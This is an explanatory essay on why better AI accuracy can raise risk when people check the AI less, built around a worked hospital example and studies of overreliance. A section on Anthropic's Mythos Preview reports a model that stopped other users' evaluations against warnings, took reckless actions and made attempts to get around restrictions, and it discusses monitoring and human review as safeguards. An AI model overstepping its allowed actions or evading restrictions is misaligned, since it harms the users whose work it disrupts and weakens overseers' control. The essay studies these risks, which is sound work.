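# When better AI performance makes deployment riskier because people rely on it differently

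## How a better system can carry more risk

A more accurate AI system can be less safe to use if people respond to the improvement by checking its output less closely. Suppose a hospital has a tool that summarises patients' records before a clinic. The current version gets something important wrong in four summaries out of a hundred. The doctors know this, so they check the original records and catch three of the four errors. An update halves the error rate, to two in a hundred. The doctors notice the improvement, and within a few weeks hardly anyone opens the original records. Two errors per hundred summaries now reach patients, up from one before the update.

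Nobody in this invented hospital did anything stupid. The vendor shipped a better product, and the doctors dropped a tedious check that rarely turned anything up. The better score doesn't settle whether the new version is safe or unsafe to deploy, because it measures the AI alone, while patients' care depends on the doctor and the AI together. If the doctors had kept catching three errors in four, the update would have halved the harm.

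### The terms

The vendor's figure is the *AI error rate*, the share of cases in which the AI's output alone is wrong. Patients are affected by the *human-AI pair*, a person and an AI system judged together by their final decision. The *uncaught share*, the share of the AI's errors that the person accepts, links the AI's error rate to the pair's results. In the hospital, it rose from a quarter to nearly all. The person can also add errors through a *wrong override*, which means changing a correct AI answer to a wrong one.

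*Reliance* is the extent to which a person acts on an AI's output rather than on their own checks or judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a doctor can distrust a summary and still act on it because eleven patients are waiting.

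*Overreliance* is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong and a reasonable check would have shown the error. A doctor who accepts an error that no available record could have revealed is unlucky rather than overreliant, and that problem has different remedies. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

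*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. Sometimes the person acts on wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Sometimes the person fails to act because the aid flagged nothing. For example, a doctor may prescribe penicillin because a summary left out the patient's allergy, even if everything in the summary was true. Such omissions are hard to catch by reading the output more carefully, since the missing fact isn't there.

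*Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less often or less closely than its failures call for. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so below some normative rate, and performance fails as a result. They note that moving attention to other work may be rational when an aid is very reliable, which complicates the normative rate and means that a drop in monitoring is not complacency by itself. They also report that reliability may affect monitoring only when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they do every day in a busy clinic. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, also ties complacency to competing tasks.

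An organisation can use an AI's output as *advice*, which a person weighs; as a *default*, which stands unless a person objects; or under *automation*, where it takes effect with no person deciding. The hospital could show the tool's medication list next to the record, copy the list into the chart unless a doctor intervenes, or let the list drive the pharmacy's orders directly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a finer scale of ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, beginning with a human who works with no computer assistance. Older writing also uses the word "automation" more broadly. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, applies it to any device that independently performs a function a human once performed. Advice can count as automation in this broad sense, which is also how the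 classic warnings about automation use the word.

### Routes from better performance to higher risk

In the hospital, harm rose in the most direct way, through less checking. Each check takes as long as before but finds an error half as often, so it makes sense to spend the time elsewhere. Harm rises only if the share of errors that go uncaught grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, as happened in the hospital. The rarity of errors itself contributes to this. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can review AI output, cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and disproportionately miss the rare ones.

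*Deskilling*, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with AI, adds risk more slowly. A doctor who has read only summaries for three years might open the full record, look straight at the problem and not recognize it. Ordering the doctor to start checking records again will not bring back the ability to check them. A trial of a few weeks is too short to reveal the loss.

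The organisation, rather than the person using the system, usually decides to move from advice to automation, and a good record is the natural argument for doing so. But the move makes the remaining errors more dangerous, because a wrong dose that someone may query when it is offered as advice is given automatically. The change can also happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it. If every doctor accepts every summary, the advice has become a default, whatever the hospital's policy calls it.

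People may also respond to a gain in safety by taking more risk. A flood warning that comes six hours ahead instead of one gives a family time to leave. But the longer lead time might also persuade a farmer to drive down to the low field for the cattle, or an official to delay an evacuation order until the forecast is more certain. People can then be caught in the flood even though the forecast was right.

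Wider use has a similar effect, spread over more cases. If an update halves the error rate and the hospital then runs three times as many records through the tool, the number of errors rises by half. According to Naito, failures increase when volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they also have less time for each item and catch a smaller share of the errors. Volume can grow very quickly. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

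Counting errors this way can overstate the tool's risk, though. If the extra records would otherwise have gone to a tired junior doctor who makes more mistakes, wider use prevents harm even as the number of AI errors rises. Naito holds that where errors do severe damage, what a society can tolerate depends on the absolute number of consequential failures. That seems right for patent offices and courts, where AI creates many of the extra filings. It is less convincing for a hospital, where the patients are ill with or without the tool. Naito's own analysis excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls its caseload.

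A better AI can also make a human-AI pair less accurate without any change in the person's habits. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's, some of which she already has. If she treats the two as independent, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI gives her more to double-count. In the model, this can lower the pair's accuracy when the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that she already holds, exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight she puts on the AI's signal and 1 means no discount. The threshold is one half at β = 1. For people who discount the AI as heavily as the real workers Kong and colleagues studied, with an estimated β of 0.285, the threshold is about 86 per cent.

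### Where the idea comes from

The worry is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated what they could and left the operators the rest, which was mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She added that operators will not monitor automatic controls well once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She also observed that physical skills deteriorate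 without use, and that an operator taking over needs a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. Someone who must step in within seconds has no such chance, and must do so when something unusual is wrong, which takes more skill than an ordinary day does.

*Ironies of Automation* makes two points that apply directly to updates. Automated plants at the time may have been relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may also require the greatest investment in training. The paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment, so it shows that these mechanisms are plausible but gives little evidence of how large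 they are.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. *Use* means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, and *disuse* is neglect or underuse, which they attributed mainly to false alarms. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse. An updated version with fewer false alarms may correct disuse, which is a benefit. But a manager who approves that version on its error rate alone, without asking what the staff will do differently, is close to abuse in this sense.

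Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of a changing situation, gave the problem its most quoted form, the "automation conundrum," in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over when they have to. The press release *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) lists complacency, excessive trust and boredom among the causes, all of which get worse as automation improves. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley applied the conundrum to AI and defined "more automation" as covering four things: more functions, longer durations, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks. That paper's complaint that AI is "still not that intelligent" is outdated, but the conundrum requires only a system that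 sometimes fails and a person whose job is to notice when it does.

The conundrum concerns whether the overseer can recover once the system has failed. It does not imply that total harm goes up, because a more reliable system also fails less often. Endsley expects the conundrum to undermine safety in many applications, but a particular update will do so only if the harm added by poorer recovery outweighs the harm avoided through fewer failures.

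### When relying more is the right response

Relying more on a better system is often correct, as some of the best recent evidence suggests. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking default judgments, which courts enter against people who never answered the claim. Without AI help, the reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement they had to check. With it, they accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from adopting correct recommendations than they lost through overreliance.

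In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions, people mostly showed good judgement in deferring to AI. Although only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from what both AIs had offered, which by itself might suggest that people had stopped thinking, the teams got 81.7 per cent right. People alone got a little over a third right, and the best AI on the team, picked with hindsight for each question, got about three quarters.

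Reliance does not always rise with quality. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they behaved nearly the same with both models. GPT-4o alone would have done better than the workers and GPT-4o together. Human checking can even make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made all the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

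*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports contrary evidence. On 122 low-confidence questions, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People who directly saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This matters a good deal if a deployment relies on people in the cases the AI gets wrong.

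The hospital and the court differ in how useful the checks were that people gave up. The doctors caught three in four errors by reading the record, so dropping that check let many more errors through. The court's reviewers were less accurate than the AI when working alone, and relying on it improved their accuracy. The AI's accuracy score can't be used to distinguish these situations because it contains no information about the person.

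Someone judging an update first calculates how many errors go uncaught, then predicts how much less people will check the AI's work, measures how much they rely on the current version, and tests the new version with its future users. Longer warnings, people's skill without the AI, and any move from giving advice to acting automatically each need a separate assessment. The next step is to choose safeguards, such as *seeded errors* (known mistakes placed among the AI's outputs to see whether people catch them), and *review triggers*, the events or measurements that require someone to reassess the deployed system's safety.

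## Calculating whether an update lets more errors through

A fictional hospital runs 10,000 scans a year through an AI aid. The aid marks each scan as clear or suspicious, and a radiologist sees this mark before deciding whether to call the patient back. The hospital uses version A, and the vendor is offering version B. All the hospital's figures are illustrative.

Version A gets 10 per cent of the scans wrong, or 1,000 a year. The radiologists accept 30 per cent of those wrong answers, so 300 errors reach patients. Version B halves the error rate to 5 per cent, or 500 errors a year. But the radiologists have grown used to it being right and accept 70 per cent of its errors, so 350 reach patients, 50 more than with version A.

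Both figures come from the same formula:

*errors let through = cases × AI error rate × uncaught share*

### The break-even and the floor

For the same number of cases, B lets more errors through only if the uncaught share grows by a larger factor than the error rate fell. Here the error rate halved, so the uncaught share would have to more than double, from 30 per cent to above 60. Nobody knows B's uncaught share before the radiologists have worked with B, but an assessor only needs to judge whether it is likely to be above or below 60 per cent.

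Sometimes even that isn't necessary. Under A, 3 per cent of all scans end in an uncaught error (30 per cent of 10 per cent). If B's own error rate is below 3 per cent, B lets fewer errors through even if the radiologists accept everything it tells them. This threshold is lower where staff check more carefully, so the hospitals with the most careful staff have the most to lose from an update. If the radiologists were already accepting 80 per cent of A's errors, the threshold would be 8 per cent, and most updates would meet it because there is little checking left to lose. If they accepted only 5 per cent, it would be 0.5 per cent, and the vendor would have to cut the error rate more than twentyfold to guarantee that fewer errors got through.

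Moderate improvements are therefore the dangerous ones, because a tiny improvement gives people little reason to change their habits and a huge one is safe whatever they do. To see what happens in between, suppose the uncaught share rises by eight percentage points for every percentage point the error rate falls, as on the straight line through A and B.

| B's error rate | Break-even uncaught share | Errors let through if the uncaught share follows the line | Errors let through if nobody checks |
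|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as A) | 30% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 9% | 33% | 342 | 900 |
| 7% | 43% | 378 | 700 |
| 5% | 60% | 350 | 500 |
| 4% | 75% | 312 | 400 |
| 3% | 100% | 258 | 300 |
| 2% | none: B is always better | 188 | 200 |

On this line, the number of errors getting through rises at first as the aid improves, peaks at an error rate of about 7 per cent, and drops back below 300 only when the error rate is under 3.75 per cent. Real checking may not fall in a straight line, and a different curve would put the peak somewhere else. But if a vendor improves the aid in small steps, the hospital could go through several releases with more than 300 errors getting through, even though each release scores better on the benchmark.

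A higher uncaught share doesn't prove that radiologists are checking less. Suppose B fixes 500 of A's errors, all obvious ones that the radiologists used to catch, and makes no new ones. The 500 errors that remain include the 300 that the radiologists always missed. The uncaught share rises from 30 to 60 per cent, although the radiologists check exactly as before. They have 500 fewer errors to correct, but patients are no better off because the same 300 errors still get through.

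This matches the break-even because an update that only removes errors can't let more through unless people check less well. At an uncaught share of 70 per cent, at least 50 of B's 350 errors must be either new or ones the radiologists would once have caught. An assessor who can compare the two versions' errors scan by scan can tell which errors are which kind.

### Right answers that people change to wrong ones

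The count so far leaves out wrong overrides. Suppose the radiologists wrongly override 2 per cent of A's 9,000 correct outputs. This adds 180 errors and brings A's total to 480. Suppose also that they challenge B less often, and wrongly override only 0.5 per cent of its 9,500 correct outputs. This adds about 48 errors, for a total of about 398. Counting wrong overrides therefore reverses the earlier result, with B now leading to about 80 fewer errors a year than A.

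The full formula is:

*wrong final decisions = cases × [error rate × uncaught share + (1 − error rate) × wrong override rate]*

The extra term makes B easier to accept. If B's override rate stays at 0.5 per cent, its break-even uncaught share rises from 60 per cent to 86.5 per cent. The floor also rises, from 3 per cent to 4.8 per cent, because people who accept everything don't spoil any correct answers. B's 5 per cent is just above that floor. If the radiologists stopped looking at the scans altogether, the hospital would have 500 wrong decisions instead of A's 480, which is only slightly worse by this measure.

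The same figures show whether the radiologists' checking reduces errors overall. Under A, they correct 700 errors and introduce 180, a net gain of 520. Under B, they correct 150 and introduce about 48, a net gain of about 102. If they had still overridden 2 per cent of the correct answers while catching only 150 errors, they would have introduced 190. The radiologists and the aid together would then make 540 wrong decisions, compared with 500 for the aid alone. The workers in Kong and colleagues' study were in a similar position with GPT-4o.

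As the AI improves, it gets harder for a checker to do more good than harm, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. With an aid that is wrong on 1 per cent of 10,000 scans, a radiologist who catches all 100 errors still does net harm if she wrongly overrides more than 100 of the 9,900 correct answers. When people override a good system less often, they let more of its errors through but also spoil fewer of its right answers. An assessor who counts only the uncaught errors, rather than both effects, will therefore judge good updates too harshly.

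### Errors of different severity

Adding the errors into a single total, 398 or 480, counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. In the simplest case, every AI error that gets through is a missed cancer and every wrong override recalls a healthy patient. Moving from A to B then means 50 more missed cancers and about 132 fewer needless recalls. The hospital should take B if the two errors are equally bad, but keep A if one missed cancer is as bad as more than 2.65 needless recalls. Most patients would presumably put the figure well above that.

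In practice, radiologists also wrongly override correct warnings, which leaves diseases untreated. If these cases make up more than about 38 per cent of the wrong overrides under both versions, B reduces both missed diseases and recalls, so the hospital should choose it however it weighs the two. The better choice has therefore changed from A to B, back to A and back to B, while the two AI error rates stayed the same.

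Differences in severity can also make the floor misleading, because it is based only on the number of errors. If B's remaining errors do twice as much damage on average as A's errors, the floor on the simple calculation falls from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

### More cases and harder cases

If B reads 15,000 scans instead of 10,000, with everything else unchanged, the number of wrong decisions rises from about 398 to about 596, compared with A's 480. Each patient's chance of a wrong result is still lower with B, at about 4 per cent instead of 4.8. B's yearly total passes A's at about 12,075 scans.

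The extra 5,000 scans may not be new work, though. If radiologists used to read them unaided and got 6 per cent wrong, they made 300 errors a year on those scans, and the hospital's old total was really 780. B reduces it to 596. If the extra scans are of healthy people whom nobody would have scanned before, the additional 199 errors are new harm, and the hospital has to weigh them against the disease it finds.

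The extra cases may also be harder than the old ones. Suppose the hospital had kept its difficult scans away from A, which would have got 20 per cent of them wrong. B gets 12 per cent wrong, and the hospital starts sending it 5,000 a year. With the same uncaught share and override rate as before, those scans produce 442 wrong decisions, bringing the total to about 840, or 5.6 per cent of 15,000 scans. A patient whose scan goes through the aid is now more likely to get a wrong result than under A, even though B is more accurate on both easy and difficult scans.

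Sending B the difficult scans may still help patients. B and the radiologists together get 8.8 per cent of them wrong, so patients benefit if the radiologists alone did worse. But an assessor who compares only this year's error rate with last year's could wrongly conclude either that the update helped or that it did harm.

### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic made a claim of this kind about a real large language model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners for use in cyber defence. In the model's *System Card* (2026), an account of its testing, Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model the company had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also believed the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of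 any it had released.

To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, which take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of the mountain. The added danger of these climbs can outweigh the guide's extra care. The 5,000 difficult scans in the hospital example correspond to the harder climbs.

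The comparison with the guide covers only part of Anthropic's reasoning, though. The company gave three reasons, which affect different parts of the calculation. First, a more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, especially if it is very good at breaking into computer systems. This raises severity. Second, a capable model often does things in ways that an average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. This raises the uncaught share even if the user checks just as carefully as before. Only the third reason is about people relying on the model differently. Users can get more done by giving it more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have an incentive to watch it less closely. The comparison leaves this out because the guide's clients don't stop watching.

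Anthropic reported the third effect among its own staff. Because the model had proved so reliable, staff used it broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than they had given earlier models. It usually did well, but when a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, it stopped all the similar evaluations that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. It reported a uniquely low rate of reckless or destructive actions, but more dramatic consequences when they did occur.

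Volume matters even at very low rates. Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's individual outputs. A rate just under this would produce nearly 100 attempts in every million outputs.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the likelihood of serious harm depends on both what models can do and how people use them. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people reviewed everything they produced. It would rate the risk higher if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as a senior employee might.

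The method in that document also resembles the hospital's formula. The model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds despite the safeguards, so Anthropic assesses the two separately. The attempt corresponds to the AI error, and success corresponds to the uncaught share. One of the safeguards is human review. Anthropic argued that deliberately poor work by the model would be unlikely to lead its main safety projects to fundamentally wrong conclusions, partly because staff didn't trust the model with any critical part of research without checking its work. Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable.

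Anthropic's assessment differs from the hospital case in two important ways. It leaves out honest mistakes, the only kind the scan-reading aid makes, and concentrates on actions that go against the company's intentions for the model. Anthropic also didn't calculate a total, but graded its safeguards as weak or moderate and judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. So the claim that Mythos Preview was the riskiest is an informed judgement by the company that built it. This judgement shows that the pattern is plausible at a leading AI developer, but we can't tell from it how much of the added risk came from reduced supervision and how much from capability.

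Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the guide comparison treats AI risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client who chose to go climbing. They think an AI is more like the engine of a commercial plane, with the public as passengers who can't easily stay off the flight. This is a fair point about who bears the risk, and the hospital's patients didn't choose version B either. But it doesn't change the calculation, because an airline with more reliable engines can also send its planes on longer routes over open water, where a failure is worse.

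Whether to deploy also depends on the benefits. Anthropic thought the model's benefits, especially for cyber defence, justified risks that it considered manageable. But it urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

Later changes in Anthropic's ratings are weaker evidence for the pattern. By September 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for two successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Alignment also had not improved with every release. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5, an intermediate model, slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour. When alignment slips a little, a higher risk rating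 is weaker evidence that the risk rose because people relied on a better system.

### What a benchmark does not supply

Mythos Preview also shows how misleading measurements of the AI alone can be. On every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies and decisions, Anthropic found that all the versions it had used appeared to pose less risk than other recent models. Before wider internal use, the company held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks. The checks missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. It occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests had trouble imitating. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control, and would put more weight on staged release and live monitoring.

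For the scan-reading aid, a benchmark gives only the AI's error rate on the benchmark's own mix of scans. The hospital needs that rate for its own patients, split into missed disease and false alarms. It also needs to know what share of the AI's errors staff fail to catch, and how often they override the AI when it is right. It can measure both for A now, for instance by deliberately inserting errors, but it can only forecast them for B until people have worked with it.

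The wrong override rate is easy to overlook because a hospital that investigates only the AI's mistakes will never see it. To measure it, the hospital has to review the cases in which the radiologist disagreed with the AI and find out which was right. This requires biopsies, follow-up scans or a second panel of readers, and some results take months.

Weighing a missed disease against a needless recall is a value judgement that clinicians and patients should make, preferably before anyone knows which version it favours. The number and difficulty of scans depend on the hospital's plans, so if a manager intends to start sending B the difficult scans in the spring, the assessor needs to know before approving the update.

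## Predicting how far checking will fall

The hospital's assessor can use economic models and experiments to forecast whether version B's uncaught share will pass the break-even of 60 per cent. Economists have modelled how much a sensible person would check an AI, and their models predict that checking falls as the AI improves. But when experimenters gave people AIs of different quality and recorded what they did, people in some of the experiments hardly noticed how good the AI was.

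### When a check is worth its cost

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled a recruiter using an AI to tell good candidates from bad ones. The AI scores each candidate between 0 (likely bad) and 1 (likely good), and a score in the middle gives little information. The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict without effort, or make the effort to investigate the candidate herself, which in the model always gives the right answer. She investigates only if the AI's chance of being wrong about this candidate is greater than the effort required, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to her. The general idea is older, and Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier argument by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues about how much authority to give an AI when doing so can reduce people's effort.

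Suppose half the candidates are good. A good candidate's score *s* has density *a·s^(a−1)*, and a bad candidate's score has the mirror image of it. The number *a* is the AI's precision, and at *a* = 1 the score is pure noise. On its own, the AI is wrong in 2^(−*a*) of cases. If a check costs *C*, the recruiter accepts the AI's verdict on every score below a cut-off *s\** and every score above 1 − *s\**, where

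*s\*/(1 − s\*) = (C/(1 − C))^(1/(a−1))*

She accepts a wrong verdict in a fraction *(s\*)^a* of all cases. With *C* = 0.2 and *a* = 2, the cut-off is 0.2, and the AI alone is wrong in 25 per cent of cases and the pair in 4 per cent. Other values of *a* give the following results.

| AI error rate | Cases the recruiter checks | Uncaught share | Pair's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 90% | 4% | 1.4% |
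| 25% | 60% | 16% | 4.0% |
| 18% | 39% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 12.5% | 26% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 3% | 6% | 39% | 1.2% |

When the AI's error rate drops from 35 to 25 per cent, the share of its errors that the recruiter misses quadruples, and the two together make nearly three times as many mistakes. When the error rate drops from 12.5 to 3 per cent, the share she misses rises by only about a third, and they make fewer mistakes. In the hospital's straight-line example, mistakes also rose and then fell as the AI improved, but the fall in checking was assumed, whereas here it results from the recruiter acting in her own interest.

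She gains from every improvement, too. If a correct decision is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.2, her average payoff rises from 0.81 in the top row to 0.98 in the bottom one. Between 35 and 18 per cent she makes more mistakes, but the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. An employer who loses more from a bad hire than she does would want her to check more often, but telling her to be rational wouldn't help, because her choices are already rational given her own payoffs.

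The size of the hump depends heavily on the cost of a check. Halving that cost from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the pair's peak error rate from about 4.4 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The model assumes that checks are perfect, so it overstates how much accuracy people usually lose when they stop checking. In the model, a recruiter with no AI would check everyone and never make a mistake, so any imperfect AI makes her less accurate. Dell'Acqua accepts that perfect checks are unrealistic and expects the same tension with imperfect ones, though with a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one.

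The table also doesn't show which errors get through. The recruiter keeps checking candidates the AI is unsure about, so she accepts errors only when the AI looks confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports the same habit in an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. An update that makes the AI sound more confident could therefore reduce checking even if its error rate stayed the same.

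### What it would take to pay for checking

An employer might try to restore the motive with money. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this gets expensive, in what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a worker earns a bonus for each correct final answer. Checking changes the answer only when the AI is wrong, so a perfect check is worth her while only if

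*bonus × AI error rate ≥ cost of a check*

If a check costs her $1 in time and effort, the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and $100 when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If her checks catch only half the errors, both figures double. The employer also pays the bonus on every correct answer, and the AI would have got nearly all of those right without her checks.

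Better-designed bonuses don't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that under any payment proportional to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the error rate. The same is true of paying only on a random sample of answers, or on answers that experts have already verified. For more elaborate schemes, the minimum cost they proved grows more slowly, with the logarithm of that ratio if the worker is indifferent to risk, but it still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They propose planting errors on purpose as a safeguard. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, also look to better incentives as a remedy for overreliance.

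Few hospitals pay radiologists per correct scan, but the inequality applies equally well to guilt, professional pride or fear of a lawsuit. If letting an error through feels as bad to a radiologist as doing 50 extra checks, she has reason to check a scan whenever she thinks the AI's chance of being wrong on it is above 2 per cent. Differences in how bad an error feels could help explain why two departments might respond differently to the same update.

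Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers, argues that professional norms alone may not keep people attentive when the AI rarely fails. It also says that people can check with less effort when the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, a pattern that the average error rate doesn't show. An AI that is wrong on 1 per cent of all scans may be wrong on 10 per cent of scans with metal implants and almost never otherwise. A radiologist who knows this can skip most checks and still catch most errors.

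Checking can fall suddenly as the AI improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. For any given amount of verification, her payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she hands over, so she normally does best by handing over all of them or none. A slightly better AI can therefore switch her from doing every task herself to delegating every task, and she then verifies only as much as is worth her effort, which may be not at all. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors can become more valuable to their institution, while those who are bad at it may delegate too much. They do so because the institution has more at stake in each task than they do, not because of any bias or mistaken belief.

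This means that a small upgrade may not cause a small change in behaviour. It also means that a department's average uncaught share is a poor guide to individual radiologists. An average of 50 per cent could come from ten radiologists who each miss half the errors, or from five who miss hardly any and five who have stopped checking.

### When people misjudge the AI

All these workers know how often the AI is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, asked what happens when a worker doesn't. The worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects, each of which takes some time to set up. The AI attempts the project, and the worker then reviews the result for *t* hours, which rescues a failed attempt with probability 1 − *e*^(−*t*). A longer review is more likely to rescue a failed attempt but leaves time for fewer projects.

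Suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. If the AI never succeeds, her best plan yields about 32 successful projects and 15 failures. If it succeeds 30 per cent of the time, she shortens her reviews and gets about 38 successes and 24 failures. If it succeeds half the time, she stops reviewing and finishes 100 projects, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail.

Qi and Wang conclude that a better AI helps as long as people perceive its ability accurately, and it does increase the number of successful projects, which is their measure. But in this example the number of failures also more than triples, and the share of projects that fail rises from 32 to 50 per cent. That might be fine for a firm that can discard failed projects, but it would be alarming in a clinic, where each failure affects a patient. Once the worker has stopped reviewing, she can't review any less,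 so any further improvement in the AI reduces failures.

The reversal that Qi and Wang call the scaling paradox occurs only when a worker overrates the AI. Suppose the AI succeeds 30 per cent of the time and she believes it succeeds half the time. She stops reviewing its work, as she would with an AI that did succeed half the time, and gets 30 successes and 70 failures out of 100 tasks. She would have had more successes with an AI that never worked. Underrating the AI is less dangerous because output still rises with each improvement, though more slowly.

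Experience may not correct the mistake. Qi and Wang point out that the same AI performs very differently on different tasks, and that a new version often arrives before people have learned the limits of the old one. A person who overrides the AI may also never find out whether it was right. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) contrasts language models, whose performance is partly random and whose range of tasks is fuzzy, with ordinary machines such as calculators, which are predictable and do a clear set of jobs.

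The double-counting that Kong and colleagues modelled can also make people less accurate as an AI improves. Their formulas give the size of the loss for a worker who is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone, already has 90 per cent of the AI's evidence, and treats the AI's opinion as fully independent. Her accuracy falls to 75.1 per cent as the AI improves from chance to about 65 per cent accuracy on its own, then returns to 76.0 per cent once the AI alone reaches about 74 per cent. Even with complete overlap, she would lose only about 1.3 points.

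The loss from double-counting is small, and it arises only while the AI is weaker than the person. Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of about 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for the weaker Llama model, far below the 86 per cent at which their workers would have been at risk. People do double-count, though. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study of radiologists who did so while also giving the AI too little weight. For most updates, double-counting matters much less than a change in how much people check.

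### What recruiters did with a better AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested real people's skills, so every decision had a known right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or practically always, and were told which. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They received feedback on whether they were right for each of the first 12 applications, and Dell'Acqua analysed the remaining 32, which came without feedback.

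The figures below combine the averages for recruiters without AI with Dell’Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
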